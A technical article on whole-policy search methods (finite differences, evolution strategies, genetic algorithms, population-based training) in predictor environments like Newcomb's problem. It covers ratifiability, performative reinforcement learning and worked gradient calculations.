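# Evolution strategies and other whole-policy search in environments that predict the policy

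## Newcomb's problem as a training environment, and four ways to search for a policy

Evolution strategies are optimisation methods that can train an artificial agent without judging its actions one by one. They train a *policy*, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. The policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called parameters. An evolution strategy tries many slightly different sets of parameters, runs each one through the task, records the total reward, and moves towards the sets that scored well. Genetic algorithms, finite-difference methods and (in part) population-based training do much the same. Each complete set of parameters tried in such a search is a *candidate*, and its total reward is its *return*.

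Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, instead estimates how good each action is in each situation and shifts the policy towards the better actions. In an ordinary task, both approaches aim at the same policy. They can aim at different policies when something in the environment reacts to the policy itself, and not only to the actions the agent takes. For example, other drivers may know how cautious a self-driving car is, or an opponent may have read the agent's source code. Such a setting is a *predictor environment*, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem, which comes from philosophy.

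### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the person chooses, a predictor with a good record examines them and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects one-boxing. The contents cannot change after that.

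The argument for taking one box is that the predictor has probably foreseen the choice, so someone who takes only the opaque box will probably leave with $1,000,000, while someone who takes both will probably find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Philosophers associate the first argument with *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by the outcome you should expect on learning that you had taken it, and the second with *causal decision theory*, which rates an action only by what it causes.

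Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. Neal would take both boxes in any version that could be built with present-day technology. He would take one box only if the predictor worked by simulating the participant's thoughts, because the participant then couldn't tell whether they were the person or the simulation.

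Neal also states conditions that most writers leave implicit, two of which matter when the problem becomes a training task. Participants choose after the predictor has filled the boxes, with ample time to reconsider. They also play only once, so they have no reason to build a reputation for later rounds. Training keeps the first condition, since the agent still acts after the prediction, but drops the second, since a training run can pose the problem to the same agent thousands of times. Whoever runs the training can therefore set aside the argument about rationality and ask which policy a given algorithm ends up with, which is a question that has an answer.

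### The Newcomblike decision process

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines the *Newcomblike decision process*, which extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that yields the next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The Newcomblike version adds the policy π as an input to the transition and reward functions, which become T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π). An outcome can then depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, as well as on the action it takes.

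Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Let the car choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style, with other drivers unaware of the choice. Careful days will presumably come out ahead, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. Now deploy the careful car everywhere. Drivers learn that it yields, start cutting it off, and journeys become much longer than the experiment suggested. The day-by-day experiment compared actions under one fixed reputation, and deployment changed the reputation. (Game theory covers some of this ground, but it assumes that the other parties respond rationally. In a Newcomblike decision process they may respond in any way at all, which suits human drivers better.)

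The exact wording of Newcomb's problem varies in the literature, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes, and one variation matters a great deal here. In most versions the predictor forecasts the choice itself. Bell and colleagues let it forecast the policy, on the grounds that a program can randomise its actions while anyone with the source code can still work out the odds. Their version has a single state and these rewards:

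| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Write p for the probability with which the policy takes one box. The predictor expects one-boxing with that same probability p, independently of the action the agent then draws. Write M for the prize that goes into the opaque box when the predictor expects one-boxing, and m for the sure amount that the second box adds. Here M = 10 and m = 5. The expected reward of each action, given the policy, is then:

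Q₁(p) = 10p for taking one box

Q₂(p) = 10p + 5 for taking both

Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever the policy. But the expected return of the policy as a whole, J(p), weights each action by how often the policy takes it:

J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The return rises steadily with p, from 5 for a policy that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that never does. When p rises by 0.1, the agent loses 0.5 because it takes the second box less often, but gains 1 because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. For general prizes, the return is J(p) = m + (M − m)p, which is 1,000 + 999,000p with the original dollar amounts.

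### Why learners that value actions take both boxes

Bell and colleagues studied *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state (the Q-function) and use these estimates to choose actions. In a one-step problem like this one, the estimate for each action is a running average of the rewards that followed it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it explores. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours actions with higher estimates more strongly as training goes on.

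Suppose such a learner starts at p = 0.5. One-boxing earns it 5 on average and two-boxing 10, so it shifts towards two-boxing. At p = 0.1 the two actions earn 1 and 6. Both figures are lower because the predictor now usually leaves the opaque box empty, but the gap of 5 still favours two-boxing. Although its estimates are correct throughout, the learner finishes near p = 0 with a return of about 5, half of what steady one-boxing would earn.

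The general result uses a notion from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if each action it takes is best when we hold the predictor's response to that policy fixed. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because the opaque box is then full and taking both boxes would yield 15 instead of 10. Mixing the two actions is not ratifiable either, because the policy sometimes one-boxes, which yields 5 less than taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy is therefore p = 0, which always takes both boxes.

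Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in this sense, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it ends up almost always taking an action it rates highest, and that its value estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on. Standard update rules such as Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the second assumption when the learner stores its values in a table, never stops exploring, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment that responds continuously to the policy. The idea of the proof is that if the learner settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank that action below another, and a greedy learner would then abandon the policy.

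Without continued exploration, Bell and colleagues could prove only *weak* ratifiability, which requires all the actions a policy actually takes to have equal value but places no condition on the others. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement trivially, including one that always one-boxes. For example, a learner might record a value of 5 for two-boxing while it mostly two-boxes, then drift into one-boxing, collect 10 each time, and never two-box again. It would keep one-boxing because its estimate for two-boxing was outdated. Two-boxing once to explore would yield a reward of 15 and start moving the learner back toward two-boxing and its lower reward.

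How much does ratifiability cost? Sometimes nothing. In Death in Damascus, another problem from the philosophical literature, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there, and the agent earns 10 by being in the other one. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which is also the best policy, with an expected return of 5 against 0 for always choosing the same city. The trouble there is getting to it. An ε-greedy learner never mixes evenly, so it can't converge to any policy. (Ratifiable policies always exist when the environment responds continuously to the policy, but existence doesn't mean that a learner will arrive.)

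A ratifiable policy can do much worse than it does in Newcomb's problem, where it loses 5 out of 10. Suppose the first of two actions gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)², where p is now the probability of that action, and the second gives exactly 1 less. The expected return is p − 100(p − ½)², which peaks at about 0.5 when p = 101/200. But the first action is always better by 1, so the only ratifiable policy takes it every time, for a return of −24.

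### Learners that value policies

The theorem covers only value-based methods. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, for later work. They also pointed to learners that estimate expected return as a function of the whole policy. Such learners avoid the problem in principle, but Bell and colleagues did not yet know how practical the approach would be.

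Some earlier work had already assigned value to the policy, or more generally to whatever the agent chooses. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considered an agent that follows the law of effect, which means that in a Newcomb-like problem it repeats the choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. He showed, with a proof he calls trivial, that this leads to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

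This seems to conflict with the theorem, since a Q-learner also repeats what has worked, but the two differ in what they treat as the thing repeated. Suppose a record of the game above contains 50 rounds of one-boxing and 50 of two-boxing. If a single policy with p = 0.5 produced all 100 rounds, the prediction was independent of each individual draw, so one-boxing averaged 5, two-boxing averaged 10, and the record favours two-boxing. If instead 50 rounds came from a policy that always one-boxes and 50 from a policy that always two-boxes, the averages are 10 and 5, and the record favours one-boxing. Doing what worked therefore leads to one-boxing only if the record contains different policies or the predictor forecasts the individual action.

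A recent implementation scores policies outright. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision under uncertainty in which an agent holds a set of hypotheses without assigning them all probabilities and rates each option by its worst case. The agent lays a grid over the possible policies, computes the worst-case expected value of each, selects the best, and draws its action from that one. In their Newcomb's problem the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box 1, and the predictor reads the policy with accuracy q. It expects one-boxing with probability p(2q − 1) + (1 − q), so the expected return is

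10 · [p(2q − 1) + 1 − q] + (1 − p)

The coefficient on p is 10(2q − 1) − 1, which is positive when q exceeds 0.55. As expected, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

This is weaker evidence about learning than it might appear, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. That left the agent nothing to learn, and it also meant the worst-case machinery made little difference. The agent seems to one-box simply because it compares policies instead of actions. A grid search is also feasible only because this policy is a single number. Nobody can list all the policies that a network with millions of parameters might express, so a practical method has to choose which ones to try.

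### Four search methods

A *zeroth-order method* chooses policies using only the returns of the candidates, without derivatives of the environment or the policy. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Yu, 2021) describes the common pattern, which is to sample some parameter vectors, score each by its total reward, use the scores to decide where to sample next, and repeat. Finite differences, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms fit this description completely, and population-based training fits it in part. All four can arrive at one-boxing if the predictor reads the candidate being tested, because they compare returns between complete policies.

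**Finite differences.** The search starts from the current parameter vector θ. For each parameter, it runs one policy with a small fixed step δ added to that parameter and another with δ subtracted. The difference between the two returns, divided by 2δ, estimates how steeply the return climbs along that parameter. The search then moves θ a short way uphill and discards the perturbed candidates. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) describes a more general version that perturbs all the parameters at random and recovers the slopes by regression. This version needs at least one more candidate than there are parameters. Scoring a candidate can take as little as one episode, as in the method from *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

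Estimates made one parameter at a time are so noisy that in practice these methods are limited to deterministic policies, according to *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018). This is a difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where a deterministic policy either always or never takes one box. A small change in its parameters usually leaves that choice unchanged, which makes the measured slope zero.

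**Evolution strategies.** The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular perturbs every parameter at once. In each generation the algorithm draws n vectors of standard Gaussian noise, ε₁ to εₙ, and forms the candidates θ + σεᵢ, where σ is the *noise scale*. It runs each candidate for an episode, records the return Fᵢ, and updates the centre with learning rate α:

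θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Each candidate moves the centre along its own noise vector, in proportion to its return. No candidate survives into the next generation. The search maximises the average return of the candidates around θ. This average is a smoothed version of the original objective, which evens out the jumps that discrete actions and deterministic policies create. Salimans and colleagues also evaluated noise vectors in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, to reduce variance, and replaced raw returns with their ranks so that a few extreme scores could not dominate an update.

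They contrast this with policy-gradient methods, which add noise to the actions. The parameters stay fixed while the agent samples different actions from the same policy. Evolution strategies add noise to the parameters, so every episode runs a different policy. For most tasks this is a technical choice about variance, but when a predictor reads the policy, it also determines whether the prediction varies along with the score.

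For several years the method looked too inefficient for large models, and earlier applications stopped at a few million parameters. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per generation. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, their simplified evolution strategy beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on all seven models they tried. For one 3-billion-parameter model it reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run. So people training large models can now also choose between scoring actions and scoring whole policies.

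**Genetic algorithms.** A genetic algorithm keeps the good candidates themselves, at least as parents. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested one that maintains a population of N parameter vectors and scores each by its total reward over an episode. The top T become the parents of the next generation. The algorithm fills N − 1 places in that generation, each time picking a parent at random and adding Gaussian noise to all its parameters. The last place goes to an unaltered copy of the best individual, the *elite*. A single lucky episode could cause the wrong individual to be chosen as the elite, so Such and colleagues first ran each generation's top ten for 30 further episodes.

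Many genetic algorithms also recombine the parameters of two parents, but this one left that out for simplicity. It never estimates a slope. A candidate's score only determines whether it becomes a parent, and all parents are equally likely to have offspring. On 13 Atari games, with networks of over four million parameters, it performed roughly as well as evolution strategies and two standard reinforcement learning methods.

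**Population-based training.** *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combines selection with gradient descent. Each member of a population trains its own network with its own *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate. From time to time, the algorithm compares members by their recent returns. Under one of the rules used in the paper, a member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random member of the top 20%, multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training. The algorithm deliberately perturbs only the hyperparameters, while the weights change by gradient descent and successful ones spread by selection.

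In their reinforcement learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 actor-critic agents, which learn a value function alongside the policy and assign credit to individual actions. Such a population learns through both selection and gradient steps, and in a predictor environment these may push a policy in opposite directions. Selection compares whole policies, so it would favour an agent that one-boxes. Between comparisons, that agent's own gradient steps could train it to take both boxes.

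## Estimating the gradient of a whole policy

Finite differences and evolution strategies both climb by estimating a gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest as the parameters change. A policy with a single parameter θ is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let it take one box with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 the policy takes one box half the time, and p approaches 1 as θ grows and 0 as it falls. We assume that the predictor correctly identifies each candidate's p and fills the opaque box with that probability, so the expected return is J = 5 + 5p, as before.

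### A central difference by hand

Take θ = 0 as the starting point and δ = 1 as the step. The candidate at θ = 1 has p = 0.731 and earns 8.66 on average. The candidate at θ = −1 has p = 0.269 and earns 6.34. The estimated slope is

(8.66 − 6.34) / (2 × 1) = 1.16

The exact slope is 5p(1 − p), which is 1.25 at θ = 0. The estimate is a little low because the sigmoid flattens away from zero, and a step of 1 reaches into the flatter parts. Its sign is still right, so the search raises θ and the policy one-boxes more often. The sign is right because each candidate went through the whole problem, including the predictor. The opaque box was full 73% of the time for the candidate at θ = 1 and 27% of the time for the one at θ = −1.

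With exact expected returns, a smaller step would be more accurate, and δ = 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.249. But a real episode returns 0, 5, 10 or 15, so the expected returns have to be estimated by averaging episodes. Suppose each of the two averages is still off by up to 0.5. The estimated slope can then be off by 0.5 when δ = 1, and by 5 when δ = 0.1, which is four times the slope itself.

### The evolution-strategies estimator

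An evolution strategy draws its candidates x = θ + σε at random and climbs their average return:

J_σ(θ) = ∫ J(x) · φ_σ(x − θ) dx

Here φ_σ is the normal density with standard deviation σ. On the right-hand side θ appears only in the density. Shifting θ changes how often the search draws each x, but not what that x would earn. The derivative of the density with respect to θ is the density itself times (x − θ)/σ², so

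dJ_σ/dθ = E[J(x) · (x − θ)/σ²] = (1/σ) · E[J(θ + σε) · ε]

Replacing the expectation with an average over n candidates gives the update rule from the previous section. The derivation is the same with many parameters, except that ε is a vector. It never differentiates J, so it holds whether a parameter affects the return through the agent's actions, through the predictor, or through both.

Because ε has mean zero, subtracting a constant from every return doesn't change the expected estimate. Salimans and colleagues use this to show that the method amounts to a finite difference in a random direction. If the perturbations come in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, it becomes a central difference with a random step length.

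Here is one update by hand, from θ = 0 with σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and two opposite pairs:

| ε | p | Expected return | Return × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 8.23 | 4.94 |
| −0.6 | 0.354 | 6.77 | −4.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.786 | 8.93 | 11.61 |
| −1.3 | 0.214 | 6.07 | −7.89 |

The last column adds up to about 4.6. Dividing by nσ = 4 gives a slope of 1.15, and half of that moves θ to 0.57. The policy now takes one box 64% of the time, and its expected return has gone from 7.5 to 8.2. (Over all possible draws of ε the slope would average 1.03, because the algorithm climbs the smoothed return, which is less steep at this point. With single episodes in place of expected returns, one generation of four could easily point the wrong way.)

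### The action's part and the predictor's part

Write the return again as J(p) = p · Q₁(p) + (1 − p) · Q₂(p), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected rewards for taking one box and both. A small change in p affects the return in two ways:

dJ/dp = [Q₁ − Q₂] + [p · Q₁′ + (1 − p) · Q₂′] = −5 + 10

The −5 is the direct part, which comes from the agent picking up the second box less often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same. The +10 is the predictor's part, because the opaque box is full more often whichever action the agent then takes. For general prizes the two parts are −m and +M, or −1,000 and +1,000,000 with the original dollar amounts. Multiplying both parts by p(1 − p) gives the slopes in θ, which at θ = 0 are −1.25 and 2.5, for a total of 1.25.

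A standard policy-gradient estimator weights each return by how the log-probability of the chosen action changes with θ, so it measures only the direct part. At θ = 0, it estimates a slope of −1.25, but the true slope is +1.25.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this split for tasks with many steps in *Performative Policy Gradient*. Their gradient contains the usual policy-gradient term, a transition term for how the policy shifts the probabilities of the next state, and a reward term for how it shifts the rewards. Newcomb's problem has no later states, so the transition term is zero and the whole +10 comes from the reward term. Computing the extra terms requires derivatives of the environment's response, which in practice means having a model of the predictor. Finite differences and evolution strategies don't need such a model.

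### Noise in the parameters and noise in the actions

Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of policy gradients, which add noise to actions, with that of evolution strategies, which add noise to parameters. In an episode of T steps, the policy-gradient estimator contains a sum of T uncorrelated terms, one for each random action, so its variance grows almost in proportion to T. The corresponding term for evolution strategies doesn't depend on T, because the algorithm draws its noise once per episode. They therefore recommend evolution strategies when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects, and no good estimate of the value function is available.

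When the environment contains a predictor, there is a second reason, unrelated to variance, to care whether noise is added to the parameters or to the actions. Parameter noise is drawn before the episode begins and stays fixed until it ends. The candidate at ε = 1.3 in the table, for example, has a 79% probability of taking one box throughout the episode, and a predictor that can inspect the candidate can work out that probability and respond to it. Action noise is drawn only when the policy chooses, so even a predictor that knows the exact odds can't know the draw, and its prediction can't vary with it.

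In the previous section's two records of 100 rounds, one-boxing earned more on average when the rounds came from different deterministic policies, and two-boxing earned more when they came from a single random policy. The average return is 7.5 in both records, but the correlation between choice and reward has opposite signs, and a gradient estimator uses that correlation.

This assumes that the predictor can't foresee the random draws. If it could, one-boxing would always give a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version, and a learner that estimates action values would then take one box without parameter noise.

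The predictor must also respond to each candidate individually. If it responded only to the generation as a whole, every candidate would face the same prediction, and comparing them would recover only the −5. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies mixtures of policies, from which the learner draws one policy at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. A generation of an evolution strategy is a mixture of this kind.

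### Performatively stable and performatively optimal policies

Most proofs about such searches come from performative reinforcement learning, which uses other names for the same things. This field studies environments that change in response to the deployed policy, as when drivers adapt to a fleet of cautious cars. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced its two central definitions, which can be stated using V(π; π′), the expected return of policy π in an environment that has responded to policy π′. A policy π is *performatively stable* if no other policy does better in the environment that has responded to π, so that π maximises V( · ; π). It is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(π; π), the return of a policy in the environment that has responded to it.

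In Newcomb's problem, stability is ratifiability under another name, so always two-boxing is the only stable policy. The optimal policy always one-boxes.

Most earlier algorithms search for stable policies by *repeated retraining*. They solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the current environment, deploy the solution, let the environment respond, and start again. Suppose retraining begins with a policy that always one-boxes. The opaque box is full, so the best policy in that environment takes both boxes. After deployment, the opaque box is empty, and taking both boxes is still best. Retraining has settled after one round, and the return has dropped from 10 to 5.

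Stability is now easy to guarantee, but optimality has been harder. Mandal proved that a simple online learning rule drives a local measure of instability to zero at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, however the environment responds to the policy, even discontinuously. In Newcomb's problem that measure equals five times the average p, so the theorem guarantees two-boxing.

### A search with a convergence proof

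*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first algorithm proven to reach a performatively optimal policy, to any desired precision, in polynomial time. The algorithm is a zeroth-order method that maximises the return plus λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. The added term is the *regulariser*, and λ is its strength. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the policy is a table of probabilities. It assumes that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, and that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency D.

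Each round begins with a *two-point estimator*, a central difference in N random directions:

ĝ = |S|(|A| − 1) / (2Nδ) · Σ [V̂(π + δuᵢ) − V̂(π − δuᵢ)] · uᵢ

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V̂ is an estimate of a policy's value in its own environment, so each of the 2N perturbed policies must face the response it provokes. The directions need some care, because the perturbed tables must still contain valid probabilities. The algorithm draws a random vector, subtracts its average within each state so that the entries there add up to zero, and rescales it to length 1. In Newcomb's problem, the only possible direction moves probability from one action to the other. Leaving out the regulariser, the estimate is exactly (2.5, −2.5) for any δ, which says that raising p by 0.1 and lowering 1 − p by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the return.

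A plain gradient step could push a probability below zero. The algorithm therefore takes a *Frank-Wolfe* step, which works out the best permitted policy on the assumption that the estimated slope holds everywhere, and then moves a fraction β of the way towards it. A permitted policy gives every action a probability of at least Δ. The target π̃ is easy to write down: in each state it gives Δ to every action except the one with the largest entry in ĝ, which gets the rest. The new policy is

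π + β(π̃ − π)

In Newcomb's problem, the first step raises p from 0.5 to 0.505, both with β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.001 and without the regulariser. After 400 steps, p reaches 0.99.

The floor Δ keeps the slope of the entropy bounded, since that slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang proved that every action has a probability above some positive minimum at any point where the search could properly converge. They set Δ to a third of that minimum, so the floor excludes none of these points.

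How accurate is the estimate? With probability at least 1 − η, its error is at most of order

ε_V/δ + log(N/η)/√N + δ

where ε_V is the largest error in any single policy evaluation. The term ε_V/δ is the trade-off from the central difference above, with small steps magnifying errors in the returns. The last term, δ, comes from curvature, and the middle one from using only N random directions. To bring the total down to order ε, the search needs δ of order ε, ε_V of order ε² and, up to a logarithm, N of order ε⁻².

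The number of rounds follows from a similar balance. While the policy can still improve at a rate of about ε, a step of size β gains roughly βε and loses roughly β² to curvature. If β is a small enough multiple of ε, the net gain is of order ε², so the search needs about ε⁻² rounds. Each round takes 2N evaluations, so the total is of order ε⁻⁴, again up to a logarithm, and halving the permitted error multiplies the work by about 16.

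Each policy evaluation in this count can require many episodes. Averaging noisy episodes until the error falls to ε² takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ episodes, which would bring the total to ε⁻⁸. That is probably an overestimate, because random errors partly cancel across the N directions and the bound does not account for this.

### What the regulariser is for

A search that follows gradients can stop at any *stationary* policy, one that no small change improves to first order. To get from there to an optimal policy, Chen and Huang proved that for any two policies π₀ and π₁,

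V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G(π₀)/D − (μ/2) · ‖π₁ − π₀‖²

V is now the regularised value of a policy in its own environment, and G(π₀) is the largest first-order gain available at π₀. If π₀ is stationary, G(π₀) is zero, and if μ is also zero or positive, π₀ is optimal. The constant μ falls as rewards and transitions respond more strongly to the policy, and it rises with λ if the transitions respond weakly enough. Roughly, then, μ ≥ 0 requires the regulariser to outweigh the environment's response. When μ is negative, the theorem guarantees only that a nearly stationary policy is within ε + |μ||S| of the optimum.

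A coordination game from Bell and colleagues shows that a search can follow the correct gradient to the worse of two local optima. The agent chooses a or b against an opponent who follows the same policy. They get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. With p now the probability of a, the expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)², and its slope, 6p − 2, is negative whenever p is below 1/3. A search that starts at p = 0.2 therefore goes to "always b" and earns 1 when it could have earned 2. This happens even though the gradient includes the opponent's response.

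Entropy regularisation can remove that hill. With λ = 1.5, the regularised return in this game has a single peak at p ≈ 0.91, which the search can reach from any starting point. But a policy with p = 0.91 earns an actual reward of 1.66 instead of 2.

Newcomb's problem doesn't need the regulariser, because the return is linear in p and the search can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Adding it makes the resulting policy worse. μ depends on how strongly the rewards respond to the policy, and here they respond strongly. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the paper requires, its formula for the one-step game reduces to μ = λ − 3.77. Meeting the theorem's condition therefore takes λ of at least 3.77, and the policy that maximises the regularised return then takes one box only 52% of the time. Even λ = 0.5 raises this to just 66%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,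 so a small λ is the better choice for this problem, even though the theorem then doesn't apply.

### The simulation

Chen and Huang tested their zeroth-order search in a small artificial environment with five states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. An agent that always takes the same action therefore earns 1 per step, while one that picks uniformly at random earns 0.25. Both the search and repeated retraining started from the uniform policy and ran for 401 iterations. Retraining stayed at the uniform policy, which is performatively stable because every action earns 0.25 in the environment it produces, so no other policy would do better there. The search scored well above the uniform policy, with or without the entropy term in the score.

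This supports the algorithm more than it supports the theorem. With these settings, the paper's formula gives a μ below −80,000 in an environment where no policy can collect more than 20 in total discounted reward, so the guarantee is uninformative for this run. A larger λ wouldn't help, because the transitions respond so strongly that raising λ makes μ more negative.

The search started from the uniform policy, which by symmetry is stationary for the performative objective too, so the true gradient there is zero even with the environment's response included. The search presumably left this point because a Frank-Wolfe step covers the same fraction β of the distance to its target however small the estimated slope is. Gradient ascent takes steps proportional to the slope, so it would have hardly moved at first. The policy evaluations also had no sampling noise, because Chen and Huang computed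 each policy's value by value iteration, using a known model of the environment. A search that had to play episodes would have faced errors in some 800,000 evaluations.

### Later methods

Basu and colleagues turned their three-term gradient into a learning algorithm. On a gridworld, the standard test for this kind of work, it reached an average value of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while one method that aims for stability stayed near 0 and another made no notable progress. Their convergence theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Even for the class of environments they analyse most closely, it allows a permanent shortfall of about R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. That is half the range of possible values, which runs from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ). In a one-step game with rewards up to 15, the theorem would not rule out two-boxing, which falls only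 5 short of the optimum.

*Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method computes the direct part of the gradient in the usual way and keeps a running estimate of the rest, which it corrects with two-point measurements. In Newcomb's problem at θ = 0, the direct part is −1.25 and the central difference with δ = 1 gave 1.16. The difference between them, 2.41, is a first estimate of the predictor's part, whose exact value is 2.5. Later measurements only correct this estimate, so the noise from random directions shrinks as the estimate improves. Ordinary zeroth-order methods don't reuse earlier estimates, and with a single random direction their noise grows with the number of parameters.

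On a gridworld, their method did best among those that learn about the environment's response only by trying policies. The algorithm from Basu and colleagues was faster, but in that comparison it was given the exact derivatives of the response, which are unavailable when the predictor's internals are hidden.

Chayti and colleagues also distinguish the number of episodes from the number of different policies the environment has to respond to. Running more episodes with each policy can greatly reduce the number of policies needed without raising the total number of episodes. This matters if the predictor needs time to study each new policy. If the predictor keeps changing, the best policy may change with it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses zeroth-order methods for the corresponding problem in prediction and measures how far they fall behind an optimum that moves over time.

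When the predictor is a program, the two runs of a central difference can use the same random numbers, as in an ordinary simulation, so that much of the noise cancels. Chayti and colleagues argue that performative problems rule this out because the two policies produce different distributions of outcomes. They are right when the predictor is a population of drivers or loan applicants. But in a simulated Newcomb's problem, both runs can share one random number that decides whether the box is full and another that chooses the action. With single episodes at θ = 0 and δ = 0.1, this cuts the standard deviation of the estimated slope from about 39 to about 12. The estimate stays unbiased because each candidate still faces a prediction based on its own p.

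## Checking that the predictor responds to the candidate being scored

So far, each candidate has faced a prediction based on its own p. Searching over whole policies doesn't guarantee this, because the predictor may examine a different copy of the policy, or examine it before the search changes the parameters. If the predictor never responds to these changes, an evolution strategy ends up taking both boxes, as a Q-learner does.

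### How much of the prediction has to move

The *response weight* w is the share of the prediction that depends on the candidate being scored. The rest depends on something else, such as other candidates or earlier behaviour, which one-boxes with some probability r. The predictor then fills the opaque box with probability wp + (1 − w)r, and the candidate's expected return is

J = M[wp + (1 − w)r] + m(1 − p)

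The candidate has no influence on r, so the slope in p is

dJ/dp = Mw − m

One-boxing more often always gives up the full m but gains only the fraction w of M, so the search moves towards one-boxing only if w exceeds m/M. This threshold is 0.5 with the payoffs from Bell and colleagues, and 0.001 with $1,000,000 and $1,000. In the second case, it would be enough for the predictor to examine the actual candidate one time in 500 and guess the rest of the time. The inaccurate predictor of Aryal and colleagues fits the same formula with w = 2q − 1 and r = ½. Their switch at an accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to a response weight of 0.1, which is m/M for their prizes of 1 and 10.

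Below the threshold, the search can lower the average return for many generations. Suppose 30% of the prediction follows the candidate being scored (w = 0.3) and the other 70% follows the centre of the search. The slope is 3 − 5 = −2, so within each generation the candidates that take both boxes more often score higher, and the centre moves towards them. The opaque box is therefore empty more often in the next generation. Starting from near-certain one-boxing, the average return falls from 10 to 5, even though every update favoured the higher-scoring candidates. A steadily falling average is a reason to check the predictor's input, although a learning rate that is too high can also cause it.

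### A predictor that reads or simulates the candidate

The response weight w is 1 if the predictor loads the candidate's own parameters, including the noise, and calculates p from them. Bell and colleagues note that this calculation may not be feasible even with the source code, but that a predictor can always estimate the probabilities by sampling. Sampling also gives a w of 1 if the predictor fills the box with probability equal to the share of sample runs that one-boxed. One sample run is enough, because it one-boxes with probability p.

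Other ways of using the samples make w depend on p. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models predictors as sampling the agent's policy and applying some function to the results. In one of its examples, the predictor forecasts an action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the policy's probability of taking it, as if four samples in a row had to agree. In Newcomb's problem, this rule fills the opaque box with probability p⁴. The response weight is the slope, 4p³, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.5. The return is 5 at p = 0, falls to 3.1 at p = 0.5 and rises to 10 at p = 1. A search that starts at p = 0.4 will therefore end up two-boxing, even though the predictor examines every candidate.

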